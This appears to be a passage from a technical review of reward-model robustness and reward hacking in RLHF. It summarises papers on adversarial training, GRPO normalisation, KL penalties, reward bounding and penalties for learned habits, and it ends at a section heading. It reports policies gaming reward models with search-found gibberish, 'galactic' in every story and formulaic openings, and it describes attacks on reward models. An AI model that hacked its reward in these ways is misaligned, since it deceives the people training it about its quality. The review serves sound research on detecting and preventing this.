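The best recent evidence comes from Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B on public preference data and tested five additions to the usual loss:

- Embedding perturbation, or projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the token vectors by a small distance ε in a direction that increases the preference loss. The model then trains on both the shifted and the original versions.
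- Paraphrase consistency uses another language model to reword each response, and penalizes the squared difference between the two scores.
- String-edit training makes one crude change to a response, such as deleting a character or repeating a word.
- Token-swap training uses the slope of the reward to pick a replacement token that is likely to raise the score.
- Inserted-sentence training adds an unrelated sentence.

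PGD is the closest of these to a gradient penalty. For small ε, the highest loss within that distance is approximately

loss + ε · ‖slope of the loss with respect to the token vectors‖

The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss equals the slope of the score gap multiplied by 1 − σ(gap). This factor is 0.5 when the two responses have equal scores, but only 0.018 when the preferred response scores 4 higher. PGD therefore has little effect on pairs the reward model already ranks confidently, whereas a gradient penalty on the reward itself would apply to them in full.

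The training methods based on string edits, token swaps and inserted sentences use a one-sided penalty:

w · max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²

The one-sided penalty is zero when the edit lowers the score. Deleting "not" from response A can therefore take the score from 3 to −3 without penalty, while a symmetric penalty would be 36 before weighting. The one-sided version doesn't require a measure of distance between texts, but it assumes that a random edit rarely improves a response. That assumption is usually right, though adding "not" to response B would be an exception.

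Tamber and colleagues tested the reward models on 100 prompts, each with one good response and three bad ones that every model had ranked below it. They edited the bad responses for up to 512 steps, trying 256 candidates at each step, and counted a success when an edited response outscored the good one. The edits were string edits, token swaps, and fluent word swaps, which a language model proposes to fit the context. For inserted sentences, they instead added an unrelated sentence to the good response and counted any increase in its score as a success. The table gives success rates, where lower is better, and average accuracy on two benchmarks for the main setting of each method.

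| Training | String edits | Token swaps | Fluent word swaps | Inserted sentences | Benchmark accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Paraphrase consistency | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| String edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
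| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

PGD training made token-swap attacks harder, but not as hard as token-swap training did. The attacks took an average of 94 steps after ordinary training, 123 after PGD training and 258 after token-swap training. Quadrupling ε still left the success rate of token swaps at 91.3%, while stronger token-swap training reduced it to 42.0%.

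The likely reason is that text is discrete. The main setting for ε was about 0.0001, so the shifted vectors almost certainly stayed much closer to the original token than to any other. PGD makes the reward flatter near the original token, but both an attacker and a policy jump from one token to another. A much larger ε might reach other tokens, but Tamber and colleagues aimed for settings that still lowered the loss on held-out comparisons, so they didn't find out what stronger smoothing would do if it were allowed to reduce accuracy.

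Training for paraphrase consistency had almost no effect on these attacks, even though it seems to address the right problem, since A and C should have equal scores. A paraphrase of an ordinary response is another ordinary response, so the training does little to constrain scores on the damaged text that the attacks produce. It may still make scores less dependent on wording, which these attacks don't measure. According to the same paper, reWordBench, which proposed paraphrase training earlier, hadn't tested it against such attacks or in RLHF.

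### Weak transfer between attacks

Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection from another. After training on inserted sentences, attacks of that kind almost never worked, but token swaps still succeeded 92.0% of the time. String-edit and token-swap training each protected fairly well against the other's attacks but did little against inserted sentences. PGD had no consistent effect on inserted sentences. Their success rate was about 4% with both a smaller and a larger ε, which was higher than with ordinary training.

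Tamber and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the strength of each training method and resistance to each attack. For token swaps against reward models, the correlation was 0.87 with token-swap training, 0.35 with PGD and 0.01 with paraphrase consistency. PGD worked better on retrievers, which find relevant passages for a search query, with a correlation of 0.62. On rerankers, which put the retrieved passages in order, stronger string-edit training made sentence-insertion attacks more successful.

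None of the methods did much to prevent fluent word swaps from fooling the reward model, and these attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time in the main comparison. This could be a problem in RLHF, where the policy usually writes fluent text. However, the figures probably overstate the errors, because some swaps may have improved the response, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some are valid in context. In one example, the original response complied with a harmful request, and the edits added statements that the result would be dangerous and illegal. A good reward model might also score the edited response higher.

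A low attack success rate can also be misleading, because the search may have been too small. String edits succeeded against a specially trained retriever only 9.3% of the time with a smaller search, but 78.0% of the time with the full search. RLHF is also a long search, so a reward model that withstands a short attack may still fail during training.

### The test in RLHF

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B policies with a form of REINFORCE, using either an ordinary 8B reward model or one with the combined training. Gemini 3 Flash judged the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. The table shows how policies trained with the combined reward model did against those trained with the ordinary one.

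| Strength of combined training | KL coefficient | Wins | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 38.9% |

The differences are small but statistically significant, and the policies trained on the combined model also tended to stay closer to the reference model. Better accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't seem to fully explain these results. The high-strength reward model had a slightly higher loss on held-out comparisons than the ordinary one, yet its policies did about as well as those from the medium-strength model.

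The paper presents this as less reward hacking, which is plausible, but the experiment had no gold reward to confirm it. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model may have been hacking the reward a little, but it hadn't collapsed. It was still better than its starting point, with 55.5% wins to 39.2% losses at the lower KL coefficient.

RLHF used only the combined model, so its result doesn't show how much PGD contributed, if anything. Most of the resistance to token swaps came from token-swap training, which on its own reduced the swaps' success rate to 68.3%, compared with 64.7% for the full combination.

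Penalizing an RLHF reward model's gradient with respect to its input would test the method from control more directly. Two arXiv searches found no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest match was the gradient regularization of Ackermann and colleagues, which acts on the policy's weights rather than the reward model. A useful experiment would apply the penalty at the policy's responses as well as at the training comparisons, because Blondé and colleagues found that where the penalty was applied mattered in control. It would also need a gold reward, and dropout and weight decay as baselines.

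### Smoothness along a response

A reward model can also be smooth from one token to the next within a single response. An ordinary reward model can produce a score at every token, but because it trains only on the final one, the intermediate scores are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains them to predict the final score, a method called Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM). It adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

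smoothness = sum over tokens of (score at this token − score at the next token)²

lookahead = sum over tokens of (score at this token − final score)²

In both terms, training adjusts only the earlier token's score and treats the later token's score as a fixed target. Ideally, each intermediate score ends up equal to the average final score over all possible continuations of the response.

TCRM compares the score of a response with the score of its own beginning, while Lipschitz smoothness limits how much the final scores of two responses can differ. Suppose that halfway through a response, half of the likely continuations would score 4 and the other half −4. The right intermediate score is 0, and if the next token settles which it will be, the score should jump to 4 or −4. The smoothness term discourages jumps that carry no information, but a good predictor still has to jump when a token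 changes the expected final score.

The trained models gave different scores to responses that differed by only a small edit. When a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8, the score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. When the question asked for the capital of Italy, "Rome" scored higher than "Rome, GA", a city in the state of Georgia. A strict limit on how much one small edit can change the score would make both distinctions harder to learn.

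With Llama 3.1 8B, TCRM raised the accuracy of scores taken halfway through the responses from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy at the final token stayed about the same, at 92.5%. But in a separate test with only the smoothness term, raising its weight from 0.1 to 10 reduced final accuracy from 92.4% to 87.3%.

There is little reason to expect TCRM to prevent reward hacking, because its two terms do not act directly on the final score, which the policy maximizes. They can affect it only through the weights that all the scores share. When Nikulkov tested reward models on preference datasets other than the one they were trained on, TCRM improved final accuracy in four of six cases and lowered it in two. The largest change was a gain of 3.7 points.

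In PPO, a policy trained with TCRM was about as good as one trained with an ordinary reward model. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the TCRM policy won on 33.7% of prompts and lost on 34.3%. The main benefit was more efficient training, because TCRM's intermediate scores can replace the baseline that PPO normally learns with a second network. Using one frozen model for both the reward and the baseline reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

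## What policy gradient takes from reward scores

Even with a good distance between texts, the reason a smoother reward helped in control may not apply to language models. In off-policy imitation, the policy improved by following the slope of a critic trained on the reward, but policy gradient uses the reward differently.

### Slopes and sampled scores

Suppose a policy's action a is a differentiable function of its weights and some random noise. If the reward is differentiable too, the chain rule gives

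∇J = average of (slope of the reward at a) · (change in a per unit change in the weights)

This is the pathwise gradient. According to the survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), its variance is at most proportional to the squared Lipschitz constant of the function being optimized, so halving that constant cuts the upper bound on the variance to a quarter. This direct benefit of smoothness depends on using the function's slope.

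Policy gradient estimates the same direction from scores alone, by multiplying each sampled response's score by ∇ log π. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that this estimate works for both discrete and continuous variables but can be very noisy. Because the estimate doesn't use the reward's slope, four sampled responses that score 2, 1, 1 and 0 give the same update whether the reward changes gently around them or drops by 1,000 at the nearest unsampled edit. The drop affects the update only once the policy samples that edit, and then only through the edit's score.

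Ono and colleagues work out what one response's term does by itself. It changes the response's log-probability by about

step size · advantage · ‖∇ log π‖²

The step size is positive and the squared length can't be negative, so the sign of the advantage determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. A smoother reward makes the policy unlearn an exploit only if it brings the exploit's score below the baseline. If the score stays above the baseline by a smaller margin, the policy still learns the exploit, perhaps more slowly.

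### With and without a value function

In off-policy imitation, a spike in the reward also distorted the critic, whose errors could compound because its training targets were computed from its own estimates. GRPO and RLOO have no critic, so a spike affects only the responses that receive the spiked reward and, through the baseline, the others in their group.

PPO is in between, because it keeps a value network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. The network's errors enter the advantages, although the policy doesn't follow the network's slope. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a setup in which the final score enters a token's advantage with a weight of 0.95^k, where k is the number of tokens still to come. A hundred tokens before the end, that weight is 0.6%, so nearly all of the token's reward signal comes through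 the value network's predictions.

The network's training targets in this setup are the rewards that actually followed, not its own estimates, so its errors don't feed back into its targets as they do in off-policy control. But very large rewards make the targets more variable and harder to fit. Fu and colleagues found that the network's loss was much steadier when they kept the reward between 0 and 1. This is a good reason to limit extreme scores under PPO, but it has less to do with the Lipschitz penalty, which limits how fast scores change between similar responses.

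### Normalization cancels the scale

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can change the advantages a great deal. Here are three groups of four responses:

| Scores | Advantages without the division | Advantages with the division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00, 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1.00, 1.20, 1.40, 1.60 | −0.30, −0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
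| 1.00, 1.02, 1.04, 5.06 | −1.03, −1.01, −0.99, 3.03 | −0.59, −0.58, −0.57, 1.73 |

The scores in the second group are ten times as far apart as those in the first, but the normalized advantages are the same. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that shifting or rescaling a group's scores never changes these advantages. A regularizer that shrinks every gap by the same factor therefore changes nothing under GRPO. With only two responses per prompt, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores are.

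A real smoothness penalty wouldn't shrink all gaps equally. Suppose the last response in the third group is an exploit, and smoothing lowers its score from 5.06 to 1.06, which makes the third group identical to the first. Without the division, the exploit's advantage falls by 99%. With it, the advantage falls only from 1.73 to 1.34. The exploit still has the highest score, and the policy learns it almost as fast.

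Normalization also enlarges noise. If four responses are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, GRPO gives them advantages as large as if the differences were real. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division from GRPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6% with a Bradley-Terry reward model. It made little difference on math problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. So if a penalty shrinks real differences in quality more than noise, GRPO will scale the noise back up.

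Researchers disagree about whether normalization causes reward hacking or prevents it. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame it for hacking in image generation, where a reward model gave nearly equal scores to similar images and the policy drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. Fu and colleagues saw no hacking when they trained a 2-billion-parameter language model with GRPO, and they credit normalization. Both accounts have some merit, because with five responses per group, as in Fu and colleagues' runs, no normalized advantage can exceed 2, however extreme the score, but when a group's scores are close, normalization can amplify tiny errors to that size. Normalization doesn't reliably prevent hacking, though, since the student model that Chi and colleagues trained with GRPO against a frozen discriminator learned to hack the discriminator.

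### Without normalization, a smaller reward is a stronger KL penalty

RLOO subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation, and so does the variant of GRPO that Ono and colleagues used. Halving the reward then gives the objective

½ · r − β · KL = ½ · (r − 2β · KL)

The ½ in front affects only the step size, so halving the reward is the same as doubling the KL coefficient. If β is 0.05 and a regularizer halves every gap between scores, the policy trains as if it had the original reward model and a β of 0.1. It stays closer to the reference model and takes longer to reach the region where the reward is wrong. The regularized reward model would look safer on a chart of quality against training steps, but a developer could get the same result by keeping the original reward model and doubling β.

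This could explain part of two earlier results. Hong and colleagues tested BSR with RLOO, and BSR may let the network separate responses with smaller scores. Tamber and colleagues trained policies on their robust reward model, and those policies stayed closer to the reference model, as they would if robust training had narrowed the gaps between scores. Both explanations depend on whether the regularizer compressed the scores and whether anything rescaled them afterward.

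GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation s, which has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by s. Vojnovic and Yun mention a default β of 0.04 in a widely used training library. With that default, the coefficient in the reward model's own units is only 0.0009 for the first group in the table, where s is 0.022, and 0.009 for the second. GRPO therefore weakens the KL penalty most on prompts where the reward model's scores differ least between responses.

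Switching normalization off without changing β therefore also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, makes this point about rewards between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of such rewards is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. Without the division, the KL penalty can dominate and suppress improvement.

### Why flat rewards teach slowly

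Developers want a reward that is hard to exploit, but it also has to teach the policy something within a reasonable number of steps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how this depends on reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. Let V be its average over the training prompts at the start of training. They proved that the time policy gradient needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

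V^(−1/3)

This holds for both the learned reward and the true reward. When all likely responses score about the same, every advantage is close to zero, and so is the gradient. The proof also shows that the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. If a regularizer halves all the gaps between scores, V falls to a quarter of its value and this minimum time rises by about 59%. The theorem gives only a lower limit, so the actual delay could be much longer.

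An accurate reward model can still have this problem, because accuracy depends only on how the model ranks responses. In a simplified setting where every response has its own adjustable weight, Razin and colleagues showed that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. The same reward model can also have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so the best reward model depends on the policy being trained.

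The experiments used an existing reward model as the true reward and five proxies trained on its labels, with different shares of comparisons between the policy's own responses. They also included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance, made by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. Each run trained a Pythia 2.8B policy with RLOO against one of these seven rewards.

The perfectly accurate but flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the proxies did. The proxies' accuracy on the policy's own responses was 59% to 66%. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.83. It was weaker in other setups, at 0.41 for a 1B policy and 0.26 when the researchers first fine-tuned that policy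 on different data. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

The flattened reward is an extreme case. These runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, so multiplying the reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts had the same effect as raising the coefficient to 50 there, and the policy could learn almost nothing from those prompts. GRPO would have canceled the factor almost completely, but the GRPO runs in the paper used only ordinary public reward models. In those runs, high variance didn't guarantee a good result. For Pythia 1B, training on the reward model with the highest variance (0.549) raised that model's own score the most, by 0.477, but raised the true reward by only 0.080. Training on the one with the lowest variance (0.405) raised its own score by 0.296 and the true reward by 0.131.

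Regularizers that flatten the reward therefore slow learning most clearly when there is no normalization. Slower learning also means less reward hacking within a fixed number of steps. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) uses the same theorem to justify the opposite adjustment, spreading rewards out.

### Equal scores for equally good responses

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that the source of the variance matters more than its amount. Differences between good and bad responses are useful, while differences between equally good ones give the policy something irrelevant to learn. They call a reward model oversensitive if it separates responses of equal quality. For a tolerance ε, oversensitivity is

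P(|r(a) − r(b)| > ε, given that a and b are equally good)

For example, one leading reward model scored answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, though both answers are correct. Jack Sock, who didn't win, scored −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

The remedy requires no new training. It scores each response four times, with a different random 2% dropout each time, and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. For every pair of responses, it then estimates the probability that their scores differ by less than a set amount Δ. Responses go into the same group only if this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in the group. Each response receives its group's rank as its reward.

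With Δ = 10 and a threshold of 0.8, two responses scoring 12 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, can share a group because the probability that they are within 10 points of each other is 92%. If the second response scored 2.5, the probability would be 64%, below the threshold, and the two would get different rewards.

Grouping is close to the opposite of smoothing, because the reward is flat within a group but jumps by a whole point between groups, even for two responses whose original scores hardly differ. If policy gradient needed a small Lipschitz constant, grouping should make training worse.

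In a controlled test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons, 80% of which rewarded following instructions and 20% hedging words such as "possibly." A policy trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and became less accurate. Grouping the scores limited both effects. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO against four public reward models, with three runs per setting. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. The starting model scored 47.2%.

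| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Grouped, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Grouped, β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Across three benchmarks, grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never worse by that much. This threshold is lenient enough that the drop to 33.4% doesn't count as a loss, because one of the three runs collapsed and raised the standard deviation to 28 points.

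For both Skywork models and GRM (the hidden-state method of Yang and colleagues), raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.05 on the raw scores helped more than grouping the scores at the lower β. For ArmoRM, the stronger penalty hardly helped, while grouping roughly doubled the accuracy, though the raw runs varied widely. With GRM at the lower β, grouping reduced the policy's decline but still left it below its starting point.

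Grouping also has drawbacks. On a benchmark with several correct answers per question, it led GRM to treat more equally good pairs as equal (79%, up from 41%) but to rank fewer good-versus-bad pairs correctly (83%, down from 97%). When all the responses to a prompt fall into one group, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, so some of the protection could come from fewer effective updates. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that grouping may slow learning.

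### Bounding the reward

Preference As Reward (PAR), the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps small differences and compresses large ones:

reward = σ(r(response) − r(reference response))

By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that the response beats one from the reference model. A lead of 0 gives a reward of 0.5, a lead of 5 gives 0.993, and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. Once a response is well ahead, the policy gains almost nothing by raising its score further. The ranking of responses stays the same, so an exploit with the highest raw score still gets the highest reward.

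They trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with the starting policy's. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a full epoch and at each run's best checkpoint. "Minimum-maximum scaling" maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1.

| Reward used in PPO | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
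| Score minus mean, divided by standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Minimum-maximum scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR has a large lead after one epoch, but the lead disappears when the methods are compared at their best checkpoints. As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, PAR kept the policy from collapsing but didn't raise its peak performance. That is still useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. However, a Llama 3 8B policy trained on HH-RLHF began to hack PAR late in training.

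Minimum-maximum scaling did nearly as well, although it is almost a plain rescaling and can't make an exploit less attractive relative to other responses. It probably worked by shrinking the reward relative to the KL penalty and making the value network easier to train. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the scores less, and it failed. PAR also shrinks the scores, because the sigmoid turns a one-point gap into less than a quarter of a point even where it is steepest. At a fixed β, this is equivalent to making the KL penalty at least four times as strong.

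Two results suggest that the shape of the curve also helps. PAR had a higher win rate than raw scores with a KL coefficient of 0.1, although the two runs reached similar proxy rewards. In a second epoch of training, minimum-maximum scaling failed while PAR continued to work.

The paper also includes an incorrect proof that, among curves rising from 0 to 1, the sigmoid gives the least noisy policy gradient. The proof minimizes the average squared reward, but a sigmoid half as steep has a lower average. Flattening the curve further keeps lowering it, and the limit is a constant reward, from which the policy can't learn anything.

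### What a fair comparison holds equal

In the runs by Gao and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL distance. A better reward model should move the policy to a higher curve. Comparing policies after a fixed number of steps can't distinguish these two effects.

The flattened reward of Razin and colleagues illustrates how much it matters whether policies are compared by training steps or by KL distance. The policy trained on it did poorly for the number of epochs, but at equal true reward it had moved much less far from the starting point than policies trained on less accurate rewards. Steps measure how much training the improvement took, while KL distance shows how much the policy improved for how far it moved.

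Researchers can also match runs by their gain in proxy reward, as in the comparison between PAR and the stronger KL penalty. This works only when the same reward model scores both policies, because a regularized reward model has its own scale. *iADD* (2026), on image generation, compares runs both by diversity at a fixed reward and by reward at a fixed diversity.

The most useful control for a smoothness penalty on a text reward would be the ordinary reward model with its scores multiplied by a constant, so that their average spread within a prompt matches the smoothed model's. Researchers would train policies against both models with RLOO at several KL coefficients and plot the gold score against KL distance. If the smoothed model did no better than the control, its apparent safety would have come from the scale of its scores. Under GRPO the constant cancels, so the control would be the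 unmodified reward model, compared at matched KL distances. The results should include both the peak and the end of training, since PAR's advantage appeared only at the end.

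## Whether exploited responses lie outside the training data

Most of the methods above assume that reward hacking happens where the reward model has no data. If the policy is exploiting something the reward model learned from the comparisons, a smoother reward or a penalty on unfamiliar responses will do little to stop it. The penalty could even make the problem worse by steering the policy toward familiar responses that the reward model overrates.

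### Three kinds of error

A reward model can overrate a response for at least three reasons:

- Unseen nonsense is text unlike anything that annotators compared, such as a string of unrelated word fragments. Its score depends entirely on how the network extrapolates.
- Exaggerated traits are features that annotators saw and often liked, such as length, lists or flattery, but in larger amounts than they saw. If longer answers won among responses of 100 to 500 words, the score may still be rising at 3,000.
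- Label errors are wrong choices by the annotators themselves. Random ones mostly average out with enough data. Consistent ones, such as preferring a flattering answer to a correct one, don't.

The table shows which methods could plausibly correct each kind.

| Method | Unseen nonsense | Exaggerated traits | Consistent label errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness penalty | Possibly, if similar text has a known low score | Slows the rise in score but doesn't reverse it | No |
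| Hidden-state regularization | Probably, since a model that predicts text can recognize nonsense | Only if the base model's features separate the trait from quality | No |
| Adversarial negatives | Yes, once someone finds the nonsense | Yes, if the new labels are right | Only with a better judge than the original annotators |
| Out-of-distribution penalty | Yes, unless the uncertainty estimate fails | Partly, but an ensemble may share the error | No |
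| KL penalty | Yes | Partly | Partly, by limiting how far the policy moves |

The last column is the discouraging one because models trained on the same biased comparisons share the bias, so an ensemble's disagreement can't reveal it. A penalty on unfamiliar responses can even add to the error by lowering the reward for a right answer written in an unusual style. Correcting the bias requires new information about quality.

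### Gibberish that scores high

The clearest examples of nonsense absent from the training data come from *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used GRPO to train language models to raise a reward model's score, in a setup that made the language models search among meaningless text. They attacked two public 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one based on Llama 3.1, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2, and one based on Qwen3. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight attack responses with an answer from GPT-5.

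| Text | Llama version, average score | Outscored GPT-5 | Qwen version, average score | Outscored GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | | 8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack, version 1 | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack, version 2 | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A jumble of programming terms and scraps of several languages scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

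Random tokens score badly, so these reward models overrate particular sequences that only a search is likely to find, rather than unfamiliar text in general. The fragments in those sequences aren't enough by themselves to produce a high score. When Zhang and colleagues cut the version 1 responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the Llama model's average score fell from above 30 to about 7.

The study doesn't show that ordinary RLHF would find such text, because the attackers trained without a KL penalty and couldn't submit normal answers. A KL penalty would strongly discourage it. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 2,048-token response a probability of one in ten, a high estimate for gibberish. With a coefficient of 0.01, a policy that always wrote that response would lose 47 points of reward, while the best attack gained only 26 points over GPT-5's answers. A run without a KL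 penalty lacks this protection, but its policy would still start from fluent text and have to find the right gibberish by chance.

There is some evidence of milder nonsense in ordinary training. Adv-RM found long texts with gibberish in the middle that a 70B reward model scored highly, though its attacker was also looking for failures. In a run that optimized against a reward model for stories, Baldo and colleagues found stray foreign characters and malformed words in some high-scoring stories after only 15 steps. The reward model may have rewarded these fragments or just failed to penalize them.

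### When a slight preference becomes a habit

Exaggerated traits are harder to tell apart from label errors, because both start with the annotators' choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to increase one trait while changing as little else as possible, and three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per trait. Four reward models disagreed with the majority on an average of more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but about 15% for structure.

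All four reward models were trained on the same dataset, so the researchers could check which traits its labels favored. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response used it, and the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured. The reward models seem to have exaggerated the labels' slight preference for jargon into a strong one that people didn't share. Structure is more ambiguous. The models' preferences about lists mostly matched people's, but if people choose lists because they look thorough, both are making the same mistake and comparing them won't reveal it.

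Optimization can make a policy follow a modest preference at every opportunity, even if the reward model fits the labels perfectly. Suppose two responses are equally good except that one has a list. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a bonus of 0.64 points for the list reproduces the 65.5% figure. But the response with the list then always scores higher, so a policy that maximizes the score will use lists wherever it can.

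More data may reduce the exaggeration. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that style correlated more strongly with reward models' predictions than with human labels, and that this gap tended to shrink as training data and model size grew. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs in which the exaggerated version loses. These pairs serve as adversarial negatives, but only for traits that someone has already named. Average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

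*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* provides the best evidence that responses with exaggerated traits lie outside the training data. GPT-4 flagged responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off-target, wordy or repetitive. Across four policy models, the flagged responses were much further from the starting policy's responses in InfoRM's latent space than normal ones were. But the starting policy was trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, while the reward model was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The harmlessness data must contain many refusals, so an overcautious refusal can be far from the starting policy's responses and still be well represented in the reward model's training data.

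### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues saw such habits develop in two tasks where no program can check quality. In clinical counseling, the policy writes the next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy writes a short story, and the reward model was trained on human preferences between stories. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each task. When they used the reward model alone, its score kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell.

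Some habits spread to most responses. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the story-writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic," whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model doesn't score. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the Reddit forum where the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

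The "Okay" habit doesn't quite fit any of the three kinds of error. A psychologist who compares two replies can't know how many other replies begin the same way. A single reply that begins this way is familiar and harmless, and may deserve its score. The problem is how often the opening appears, which a distance penalty on single responses can't measure. A KL penalty does increase with this frequency. Raising the probability of an opening from 1% to 60% adds about 2.1 to the divergence, roughly as much as best-of-20 selection.

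Their method, Dynalize, deducts reward for bad habits as they appear. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for flaws in those that scored above their group's average. It can add one penalty at a time, written as a short description of the flaw. A smaller model then checks every response against the active penalties, and the policy trains on

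reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that the response triggers)

A penalty lapses once no sampled response triggers it. The method found 20 flaws in the counseling responses, such as asking several questions at once and telling patients what they have realized before they say so. It found 15 in the stories, including endless epilogues and skeptics who change their minds after one short speech.

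| Benchmark | Training | Peak | Step 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MindEval (counseling, 1 to 6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| MindEval (counseling, 1 to 6) | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing (0 to 100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing (0 to 100) | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize raised both the peak score and the score at the end of training, so it did more than delay a collapse. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have biased the results. However, two other judges gave the counseling policy at least as large a lead late in training. About half of that lead came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure and is close to what the penalties target. The other four criteria also improved, by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

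Dynalize's main drawback is that a second model has to check every response. It also can't act until a habit has appeared. It can correct label errors, because its penalties add a judgment that doesn't come from the comparisons, but only where the model that writes the penalties doesn't make the same mistake as the annotators.

### Retraining on the discovered behaviors

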